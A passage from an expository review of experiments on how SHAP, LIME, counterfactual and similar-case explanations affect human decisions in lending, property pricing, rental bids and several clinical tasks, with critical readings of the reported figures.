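Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, included only classification tasks, so it can't show whether feature scores help with price estimates.

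### Adopting the model's weights

Some pilot participants learned the value of a bathroom, which suggests that explanations can change how people judge later cases. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this in two experiments, one with LIME and one with SHAP.

In the first experiment, 607 lay participants decided whether to lend money to real people from an earlier study, who had already chosen whether they would repay. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made 10 decisions alone, 20 with a model's prediction, and then the first 10 again without help. Half also saw LIME scores with the predictions. Nobody got feedback between decisions.

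| Correct decisions | Before help | With help | After help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and LIME | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

LIME made decisions worse, and the effect continued after the scores were removed. The scores showed that competitiveness strongly lowered the predicted chance of repayment, which participants already suspected. When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw LIME scores refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The published accuracy figures imply that nearly all these predictions were correct.

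People shown LIME scores counted competitiveness twice, as Green and Chen's participants had done with prior convictions. Here the scores made the problem worse by drawing attention to one feature and away from the overall prediction. They gave the prediction about 27% less weight.

People continued to give more weight to competitiveness and patience after the help ended. LIME had also shown that agreeableness, the trait they initially relied on most, hardly mattered to the model. They relied on it less while the scores were on the screen, but afterward went back to relying on it as before.

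The second experiment tested 153 professionals from the German real-estate industry. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), balcony and the local share of Green Party voters. Before and after pricing eight apartments, they used sliders to enter how much they thought each feature added to the price. One group priced the eight apartments without help, one saw a model's estimates, and one saw both the estimates and SHAP scores in euros.

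The experts' slider values changed by an average of €166 without help, €165 with the estimates alone and €299 with SHAP. Bauer and colleagues estimate that SHAP moved people's beliefs about a quarter of the way towards the displayed scores. At that rate, an expert who thought a feature added €200 and saw a score of €600 would revise their estimate to about €300.

Experts changed their beliefs about 50% more when the SHAP score had the same sign as their original belief. The difference was largest for beliefs they held confidently. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say that a rational person would treat confirming and conflicting scores alike. That is true only if the person knows how reliable the model is, because someone unsure of its quality could reasonably take a surprising score as a sign that the model is wrong.

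The experts also applied what they had learned to a different market. Each priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, without help.

| Green vote in the district | No help earlier | Estimates only | Estimates and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, SHAP scores for districts with a high and a low Green vote differed by about €1,265. In Chemnitz, the average estimates of experts who had seen those scores differed by almost €3,000 between the two kinds of district, although the experts had no evidence that the pattern held there. Their estimates were not significantly more or less accurate than the other groups'. Each expert estimated only one Chemnitz apartment, so the averages come from small groups and the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

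### Rental bids with a biased model

If people adopt a model's weights, they may also adopt its bias. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) analysed bids by 459 online participants acting as travel agents for New York rentals. They had to meet the host's hidden asking price while bidding as little as possible. A control group had no model. The others saw a prediction of the asking price from a model with either a high or a low racial bias, and half of them also saw each feature coloured by its SHAP score. With the high-bias model, the colours showed that having a black host lowered the predicted price considerably.

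Overall, participants with the high-bias model bid less for black hosts' listings than for white hosts', by a median of 8.2% of the client's budget. With the low-bias model, the gap was 0.4%. Seeing SHAP scores widened the gap instead of prompting people to correct the bias. In pairs of similar listings that differed mainly in the host's race, the median gap was zero without the scores and 3.6% of the budget with them (p = 0.03), or about $7 on a $200 budget. Wang and colleagues suggest that people took the scores as evidence of a real pattern in the market, much as Goyal and colleagues' participants did with women's colleges.

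Among comparable listings in the source data, black hosts charged $135 a night on average and white hosts $162. Offering black hosts less could earn participants more, so the wider gap in bids isn't evidence that SHAP made their price estimates less accurate. It does show that displaying a model's use of race didn't lead people to reject it.

The racial gap disappeared when participants made ten more bids without the model, whereas Bauer and colleagues' participants kept some of what they had learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that ten assisted bids without feedback were too few for learning. But the German experts' beliefs changed after only eight explained estimates, also without feedback. The experts had three varying features to follow, each with a score in euros, while the bidders had 21 coloured ones. Some bidders may also have been willing to follow a model that used race but not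 to use race themselves.

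## Clinicians given feature scores with a patient's predicted risk

Doctors and nurses know things about a patient that aren't in the model's data, such as how ill the patient looks or how they reacted to the last dose of a drug. The lay participants who judged defendants and apartments had only the data in the table.

Feature scores might help clinicians combine what they know with what the model has calculated. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 40%, and the scores show that a fast pulse accounts for most of the increase over the average patient's risk. A nurse who has just watched the patient climb the stairs can give the pulse less weight. Given only the 40%, the nurse wouldn't know how much the pulse had raised the estimate.

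Most clinical experiments can't test how clinicians use information the model lacks, because they use written cases taken from records, which give clinicians much the same information as the model. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat such cases. Eleven said a bedside check would be a useful next step, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to judge whether extra fluid would help. Neither the clinicians nor the model had the results of such checks.

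### Low blood oxygen during surgery

The best-known result in favour of SHAP in medicine comes from Lundberg, Nair and colleagues' *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017, final version 2018). They built a model from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals to predict when a patient's blood oxygen saturation would fall to 92% or lower.

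The display shows the risk as a multiple of the normal odds and splits that multiple into factors. In one example, a high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2, so the patient's odds are 2.4 times normal. These factors are feature scores in another form, since scores that add on a logarithmic scale multiply on an ordinary scale.

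Five anaesthetists estimated the risk from replayed surgery data. Each had the model's help on half the cases and worked alone on the other half, so nobody judged the same case twice. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with model and SHAP | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any time in the operation | 198 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes | 523 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

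The gain is large, but no anaesthetist saw the predicted risk without the scores, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out. The prediction alone could account for the whole improvement, because the model was much better than the anaesthetists at both tasks. With the predictions and scores, they closed 70% of the gap between their performance and the model's on the first task and 80% on the second. When they moved their estimate away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right, so they would have done better by copying it.

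In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that seeing a predicted risk of death made clinicians' prognoses for written cases more accurate, even without feature scores. The predictions did not change the clinicians' decisions about referring patients to palliative care or starting conversations about future care. The anaesthetists in the earlier study gave only estimates, so nobody knows whether they would have treated patients differently.

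Lundberg and colleagues hoped the scores would show anaesthetists what they could change, and about 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings under the anaesthetists' control. But feature scores don't show causes. For instance, the model predicted higher risk at high levels of inspired oxygen, which an anaesthetist could take as advice to turn the oxygen down. The predicted risk may have risen because the patients receiving so much oxygen were already in more danger.

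### Right and wrong advice on antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, each chose antidepressants for 17 written cases. Five cases came without advice. The other twelve came with a simulated recommendation, which was right in eight cases and deliberately wrong in four. In one condition, the recommendation came without an explanation.

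The recommendations appeared alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a feature list, which named four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The second gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The third was a placebo that gave only the patient's diagnosis codes as the basis for the advice. The feature list resembled a SHAP display in content, but no real model produced it.

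Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The clinicians' average scores were:

| Display | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and significantly lower, 0.262, when given wrong advice with a feature list. Jacobs and colleagues present this drop as a danger of explanations that are easy to read, but the comparison combines the harm from the wrong advice with any harm from the list. The score was only 0.036 lower with the list than with wrong advice alone, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The experiment shows that clinicians follow some wrong advice and that a feature list doesn't protect them from it, but it doesn't establish that the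 list makes their decisions worse.

Averaged over the four displays, correct advice raised the clinicians' score by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. With effects of that size, advice helps overall only if it is correct more than about 68% of the time. This threshold is rough because the gain from correct advice was not statistically significant. The simulated advice was correct 67% of the time, so the two effects cancelled out, and clinicians scored 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without. A hospital that measured only how often its doctors followed the system would see the same increase in acceptance whether the advice was accurate enough to help patients or not.

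Clinicians' confidence barely varied between conditions. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. It was also 3.67 when wrong advice came with a feature list, the condition in which their choices were worst.

Their opinions of the advice were an equally poor predictor of how they used it. Clinicians who said they knew machine learning well tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, but those who were "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Every recommendation carried the name of a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable any of the models was. This may have made it harder to use the advice well than it would be in a clinic.

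### Sepsis treatment without a known right answer

Doctors treating sepsis have to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They often disagree about the best dose, whereas specialists can at least rank antidepressants. The two sepsis experiments of 2023 therefore measured whether clinicians accepted advice but could not assess whether they should have.

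Both used the AI Clinician, a model trained on data from past intensive care patients. It sorts each patient into one of 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends the combination of fluid and vasopressor that it estimates will best prevent death in that group.

Sivaraman and colleagues showed each of 24 clinicians four patient cases: one with no advice, one with a written recommendation, one with a recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a ranking of alternative treatments. They chose cases in which the model disagreed with what doctors usually do. On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the model 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Their confidence in the treatment they chose did not change significantly.

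The clinicians chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in all three conditions with advice, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the advice. With 24 decisions per condition, each percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the chart could have had a moderate effect that the study didn't detect.

Counting only full agreement also leaves out much of what the clinicians did. Half of them accepted parts of the recommendation, such as giving the vasopressor but adding fluid, or agreeing with the plan but waiting an hour or two to see how the patient responded. Seven others never let the model influence them. Three followed the recommendation completely or not at all, depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted some part of it every time.

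In the larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed exact doses for 16 patients. Some cases came with no extra information, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with the model's doses, and some with the model's doses and a list of the most important features.

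| Information added | Change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor dose (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Model's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| Model's doses and feature list | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are average distances, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed for the same patients with no extra information. Showing the feature list didn't increase the influence of the model's doses. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, whereas the fraud analysts took longer when they saw TreeSHAP scores.

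Doctors rated the lists at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the advice that came with the lists more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

Advice also changed how much prescriptions varied between doctors. They became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than doctors usually gave and more varied when it was higher, presumably because some doctors moved towards the higher dose and others didn't. A hospital that introduces such a model to make care more uniform could therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

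### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic test to find out whether doctors catch dangerous advice. In a simulated ward, 38 doctors each saw six patients. For each patient, they read the chart and monitor, examined a mannequin, and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. They then saw advice on a screen and could revise their doses. The advice was safe for four patients and unsafe for the other two, for whom it recommended extreme over- or underdosing.

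Doctors were asked whether they would intervene if a machine were about to carry out the advice automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. Accepting 71% of safe advice and 17% of unsafe advice gives a d′ of about 1.5, the measure used for the fraud analysts, which means the doctors told safe from unsafe advice well. However, the researchers deliberately made the unsafe advice extreme, so doctors would probably catch fewer subtle errors.

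Doctors who rejected the advice could still be influenced by it. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. They moved about the same fraction of the way from their first dose to the suggested one whether the advice was safe or unsafe. This fraction is a version of the weight of advice used for house prices.

Every screen included four explanations, one of them a list of the five most important features, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have caught fewer errors without the explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence in the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. Across the whole screen, the doctors made an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.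 Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant in such a small sample. The doctors gave the explanations an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they didn't look more at the explanations they rated as more useful.

The researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe advice about each patient, so the doctors could not have spotted the danger from them and had little reason to study them. A real feature list would often be no more help if it named sensible measurements, such as blood pressure, next to a badly wrong dose.

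### Scores combined with medical knowledge

Some developers try to make feature scores more useful by bringing them closer to the way doctors reason. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did this for a model that recommends insulin doses. They used a relative of SHAP that also scores pairs of features, and chose the scores that minimise

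$$\text{misfit to the model's outputs}+\sum_k \lambda_k\times\text{violation of medical rule }k$$

A larger weight $\lambda_k$ makes the scores follow rule $k$ more closely, even if they then describe the model less accurately. One rule concerned a patient whose blood sugar rose after lunch when the lunchtime insulin dose was halved. The original method indicated that this combination lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the rule, the display showed the combination raising the dose.

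The insulin model had not changed. If it really responded to that combination in the wrong direction, the original score was an accurate warning of a fault that the revised score hid. Specialists judged 74.3% of the revised items correct in feature, direction and size, up from 52.5%, but "correct" here meant consistent with medical knowledge, not true of the model.

Eight clinicians then recommended doses for the same 40 cases in three rounds, first without help, then with the model's dose, and then with both the dose and the explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. Error is the difference between a recommended dose and the dose that a panel of three specialists agreed on.

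| | Alone | With the model's dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The fall in error from the first column to the last was significant, but neither step was significant by itself. Most of the fall came from the less experienced clinicians. Confidence was already significantly higher with the model's dose alone. Average error fell further once clinicians saw the explanations, which makes this one of the more encouraging results for explanations in medicine. But every clinician saw the same cases in each condition, and the conditions always came in the same order, so familiarity with the cases could explain part of the last step. The experiment also had no condition with ordinary SHAP scores, so it can't show whether the medical rules helped.

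He and colleagues tested wrong explanations but not deliberately wrong doses. For ten further cases, they shuffled the features and scores and left the recommended doses unchanged. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior clinicians. Their measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so some of the loss may be a drop in confidence, which would be a sensible reaction to shuffled explanations.

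Putting the scores into words is another way to connect them with medicine, but it can raise trust for reasons unrelated to the medical content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that removes one feature at a time and records how the output changes. Members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting the simpler method more. Once the researchers took format into account, this difference seemed to come mainly from a preference for text over charts. An experiment that adds a written clinical explanation to a SHAP plot therefore needs to measure whether people make better decisions, because a preference for text could raise trust by itself.

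### What clinicians object to in feature lists

In the sepsis experiments, clinicians often complained that a list left out what they considered important. One of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure (a measure of the blood returning to the heart), but the list instead included a change in blood urea nitrogen (a sign of kidney function), and it took extra effort to work out why. Another couldn't see why low urea nitrogen should favour fluid over a vasopressor, and rejected the recommendation.

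No one could have answered that question from the chart. Sivaraman and colleagues had used SHAP to explain why the model placed a patient in a particular group. The recommended treatment depended on a separate calculation of how past patients in that group had fared, which the chart did not cover even though it was labelled as an explanation of the advice.

Several doctors in the 2023 dosing experiment found the listed features physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a model is most valuable when it has found a pattern doctors don't know about, but that an explanation based on such a pattern is likely to look wrong to them. If doctors reject every unfamiliar explanation, they will reject useful new patterns as well as the model's mistakes.

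Clinicians can also find the units of SHAP scores hard to understand. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study of cardiovascular staff, most participants liked the bars and colours of a SHAP chart, but one said they hadn't known what a SHAP value was until someone explained it. Participants also asked for normal ranges and trends over time. A SHAP bar can show that a patient's potassium level raised the predicted risk, but not whether the level is abnormal or getting worse. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (2022), a study of a tool for people with the nerve disease ALS, concluded that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

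One of the cardiovascular clinicians approved of the charts because the top feature, a blood marker of heart strain, was the one they would have guessed. That is a reason to think the model is sensible in general, but it doesn't help a clinician judge a particular prediction, because the marker could just as easily rank first when the prediction is wrong.

Clinicians may also consult the scores only when they already disagree with the model. An HIV clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) would open the explanation if the predicted risk didn't match their own impression, but probably not otherwise. This saves time, and an explanation is most likely to change someone's mind when they disagree with the model. But clinicians who do this won't look at the explanation when they make the same mistake as the model.

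### High acceptance of unreliable predictions

A project on COVID-19 shows that an acceptance rate is not very informative by itself. Clinicians decided whether patients needed a hospital bed or could go home, with help from a model and explanations that included SHAP. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, published in 2025, reports the opinions of ten clinicians from this project. In a thesis by Orlowska on the same system, clinicians followed the model's predictions 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions shown to them were correct. They rated SHAP as the easiest explanation to understand and the most helpful.

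When a model chooses between two options and is right half the time, a person who follows 86% of its predictions can be right in anywhere from 36% to 64% of cases. They reach 64% if they reject only wrong predictions, and fall to 36% if they reject only correct ones. The acceptance rate is the same either way, and satisfaction with the explanations could be too. Orlowska interprets the high compliance as a sign of possible over-reliance. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the compliance the explanations caused.

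Sending home a patient who needs oxygen is also usually worse than admitting one who doesn't, just as missing a fraud cost the merchant more than declining a good customer. Accepting a model's predictions more often may therefore benefit patients only if the model is right well over 50% of the time. The accuracy needed depends on which mistakes the model makes.

Many newer studies only collect clinicians' ratings. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians rated SHAP explanations of a model's predictions between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5 on seven questions. The paper warns against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection for trustworthy cardiac* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased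 their trust. The survey did not test whether they trusted correct reports more than wrong ones.

In 2017, Lundberg and colleagues called for trials in anaesthesia during live operations. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, searched the literature up to March 2026 and found that SHAP was the dominant method of explanation. They still list the lack of prospective trial evidence among the field's critical gaps, along with the lack of any standard way to evaluate explanations.

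## Feature scores compared with counterfactuals and similar cases

Feature scores are the most common way to explain a prediction on tabular data. Developers also use counterfactual explanations, which show how a case would have to change for the model to decide differently, and example-based explanations, which show similar past cases.

### One loan application, three displays

Suppose an invented model gives each loan applicant points and recommends approval at 50 or more:

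$$\text{points}=30+10\times\text{monthly income}-2\times\text{loan}+20\times\text{clean record}$$

Income and loan are in thousands of dollars, and "clean record" is 1 for an applicant who has never missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The average applicant earns $4,000 a month and asks for $10,000, and 80% of applicants have a clean record, so the average score is 66 points. This applicant earns $3,000 a month, asks for $12,000 and has missed a payment. The model gives them 36 points and recommends rejection.

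With feature scores, the loan officer sees −16 for the missed payment, −10 for income and −4 for the size of the loan, which add up to the drop from 66 to 36. With counterfactuals, the officer sees three changes that would each be enough for approval: a clean record, an income of $4,400 or a loan of $5,000. With similar cases, the officer sees past borrowers who resemble the applicant. The lender made its loans to them before it began using the model, so it knows how those loans turned out.

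| Past borrower | Income | Loan | Missed payment | Model's recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $11,000 | yes | reject | repaid |
| B | $3,200 | $12,000 | yes | reject | repaid |
| C | $2,900 | $13,000 | yes | reject | defaulted |

Feature scores show the officer what separates this applicant's points from the average, while counterfactuals show what would reverse the recommendation, so the two can highlight different features. The loan amount has the smallest feature score because $12,000 is close to the average request, but asking for less is probably the easiest change for the applicant to make.

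The past cases show the officer whether similar people repaid their loans, information that feature scores and counterfactuals don't provide. Here they also give the officer a reason to doubt the model, since it would have rejected two borrowers who repaid.

### How software finds counterfactuals and similar cases

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, give the standard definition of a counterfactual. It is the changed case $x'$ that solves

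$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'$$

where $x$ is the real case, $d$ measures distance, $f$ is the model's decision and $y'$ is the decision wanted instead.

The result depends on how $d$ compares different columns. Suppose one standard deviation is $1,500 for income and $5,000 for loans. Raising the applicant's income to $4,400 then changes it by 0.93 standard deviations, and cutting the loan to $5,000 changes it by 1.4, so the software would show the income change first. If $d$ only counted changed columns, the two options would be equally close.

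Yacoby and colleagues' model had only nine inputs, so they could check every possible combination of input values. As counterfactuals, they kept the combinations that differed from the defendant in one respect and changed the recommendation. For their loan experiment, Cau and Spano used DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which generates several counterfactuals that change different features.

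*Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest* (2025) calls finding suitable counterfactual cases an open challenge. Its own method uses a measure of similarity that the model has learned, then scores each feature by the divisions in the model's trees that separate the original case from the counterfactual. The result is a counterfactual with feature scores attached. (The "counterfactual" version of SHAP described earlier is different, because people who use it see only scores.)

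To find similar past cases, software usually turns each category, such as an occupation, into its own yes/no column, puts the numerical columns on a common scale and looks for the smallest distance

$$d(x,z)=\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-z_j)^2}$$

between the present case $x$ and each past case $z$. This formula takes no account of the model. Two applicants can be close on ten columns and differ on the one that matters most to the prediction. Some systems deal with this by copying the model's own weights into the distance.

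### Recidivism and forest cover

The best evidence in favour of feature scores comes from Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021). They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict from tabular records whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about tree cover.

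Each person judged 32 cases. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and then answered again. The model's confidence was high for some cases and low for others. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups each saw one type of explanation as well: feature importance, feature contributions (signed scores like SHAP's), nearest neighbours or counterfactuals.

Wang and Yin judged each explanation by three criteria: whether it helped people understand the model, recognise when the model was uncertain, and trust the model when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. In the recidivism task, feature contributions met more of these criteria than the other explanations did. In the forest cover task, many of the explanations met none.

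In 2022, Wang and Yin extended the work to three experiments and two types of model, one simpler and one more complex. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports the same contrast between the two subjects. Feature contributions still did better on the familiar subject when the model was complex.

This result is substantial because the samples were large and the control group saw the prediction without an explanation. Sample size is unlikely to explain the contrast between the recidivism and forest results. If the researchers divided participants evenly in the 2021 experiments, each recidivism group had about 156 people and each forest group about 112, so the forest estimates would be only about 18% less precise.

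A plausible reason for the contrast is that people need some idea of what a feature should do before they can notice that its score looks wrong. Someone who sees that prior convictions lowered a defendant's predicted risk will be suspicious, but few people know whether a given elevation should favour spruce. However, the two tasks differ in more than familiarity, and the pilot measured what people thought they knew rather than what they actually knew. In other experiments, lay participants were right only about 60% of the time on recidivism profiles.

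Cau and Spano point out that meeting the criteria is also different from making better decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) even count Wang and Yin's experiment among those in which feature-based explanations led people to follow more wrong predictions.

### Similar cases that expose the model's mistakes

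Chen and colleagues got the opposite ranking in a much smaller experiment. They recruited 26 people, 42% of whom called themselves experts in machine learning. Thirteen did a text task, classifying short biographies by profession. The other 13 used 2018 US census records to judge whether people earned more than $50,000.

These 13 participants first judged 16 records alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions while thinking aloud. For eight records they also saw a LIME bar chart, and for the other eight they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true income for each. The researchers chose the records so that the model was right on 62.5% of them.

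Participants were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with LIME and 71.1% with similar cases. Copying the nearest neighbour's true answer would have been right only 63% of the time on this task, so copying can't explain the 71.1%. With similar cases, people and the model together were more accurate than either alone, a result called complementary performance.

Chen and colleagues' detailed breakdown gives these numbers of correct answers:

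| Model's prediction | Decisions per display | Before LIME | With LIME | Before similar cases | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 48 | 56 | 47 | 59 |
| Wrong | 39 | 14 | 7 | 18 | 15 |
| All | 104 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 74 |

Participants followed 32 of 39 wrong predictions with LIME and 24 of 39 with similar cases. But half of that difference existed before they saw any help, because they happened to do better alone on the records later shown with similar cases. Similar cases therefore reduced over-reliance compared with LIME, but by less than the full difference of eight. Every prediction came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either display worked better than showing the prediction alone.

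Most of the errors that people caught with similar cases were in decisions where the display showed that the model had been wrong about both neighbours. There were 13 of these decisions. The model was wrong in all 13, and participants rejected its prediction in 11. When the model was wrong but had been right about at least one neighbour, they rejected its prediction in only 4 of 26 decisions, which is no better than with LIME, where they caught 7 of 39 errors.

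Chen and colleagues took the past cases for this warning from the training data. A model that fits its training data perfectly would predict all of these cases correctly, so the warning would never appear. Designers could avoid this problem by using cases kept out of training.

The LIME charts also contained a sign that the model might be wrong, but people rarely used it. Chen and colleagues marked the charts in which the positive and negative bars came closest to cancelling out. The model was wrong in 20 of 33 decisions with these charts and in 19 of 71 with the rest. Participants rejected only 4 of those 20 wrong predictions, and only a few mentioned noticing that the bars nearly balanced. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that readers don't add up the bars.

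### Three kinds of intuition

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' own intuitions. They identified three kinds in the recordings that led people to reject a prediction.

Some participants had a strong view of the outcome. One who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored the model when its prediction contradicted that knowledge. LIME seemed to weaken such views, perhaps because a chart of every feature made people consider columns they would otherwise have overlooked. In eight decisions, participants who had answered correctly on their own changed to the model's wrong answer after seeing LIME. In five of these, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the model. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation after looking at only some of the features.

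Participants used their intuitions about features differently with each display. With LIME, they compared the size of each bar with what they expected, and some rejected correct predictions over small disagreements, such as a weight for occupation that was "not high enough". With similar cases, they considered whether the neighbours resembled the person and how any differences would affect income, which didn't require them to judge an exact number. Participants abandoned a correct answer even though the model agreed with it in 4 of 48 decisions with LIME and in none of 47 with similar cases.

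The third kind concerned the model's limits, which were easy to notice when the model had made two mistakes on similar people. Noticing these mistakes requires no knowledge of the subject, so Chen and colleagues expect similar cases to be especially useful to people who lack that knowledge. The five participants who had done worst alone, across both tasks, improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with similar cases. This is weak support, because people selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway.

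Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanation they were more accurate with. Eleven preferred feature scores, but seven of them had been more accurate with similar cases. Ten preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Chen and colleagues describe all their figures as exploratory. Participants were also thinking aloud, and people who are not may study the similar cases less carefully.

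A later experiment tested whether combining feature scores with similar cases would help more, but it used photographs of birds instead of tabular data. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) showed 274 people a model's suggested species, either alone or with SHAP highlighting, two similar photographs, or both. Final accuracy was 66.9% with the suggestion alone and between 63.4% and 65.5% with explanations, and it was lowest with both. People whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 88.8% of the time with no explanation and 72.7% of the time with both.

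Casolin and colleagues left the labels off the similar photographs so that they would carry the same information as the highlighting. Participants therefore couldn't see whether the model had been wrong about those birds, which was the information that had helped most in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano's loan experiment, described earlier, gave each of four groups a different kind of explanation: SHAP bars, an Anchor rule, three similar past applications or three counterfactuals. A fifth group saw the model's prediction without an explanation, and a sixth had no help. Each group had about 48 people. Everyone practised on eight loans with feedback, then judged eight test loans.

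Counterfactuals and SHAP had almost the same results, although the paper concludes that only counterfactuals improved accuracy. If accuracy were 50% without help, the estimated effects would raise it to about 60% with counterfactuals and 58% with SHAP. Neither result met the study's 1% significance threshold (p = 0.015 for counterfactuals).

A further analysis separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Cau and Spano interpret the results to mean that counterfactuals led people to follow correct predictions more often, but may sometimes have confused them when the model was right. The two claims can't both be true in a yes/no task, because following a correct prediction is the same as giving the right answer.

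A simpler explanation that fits the published coefficients is that counterfactuals helped people reject the model's wrong predictions and made almost no difference when the model was correct. In log-odds, their effect on accuracy was +0.87 for wrong predictions and 0.87 − 0.84 = +0.03 for correct ones. An increase of 0.87 would raise accuracy from, say, 20% to 37%. This would be an important benefit, but the researchers had not planned the analysis, and each person saw only three wrong predictions.

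The three similar applications had no measurable effect, although they looked almost identical to the counterfactuals, with the differing values highlighted in both. Each similar application included the model's prediction but didn't indicate whether it was right. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP bars.

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, made little difference. Cau and Spano measured it with six questions and divided participants at the median. Both groups ranked the loan's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second and the information about the model third. Cau and Spano had expected people with a low score to rely on the prediction and its confidence, and people with a high score to study the explanation. The two groups also found the task about equally difficult. The model's confidence mattered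 more. When it was high, participants ranked the information about the model above the explanation.

### Showing the expected profit

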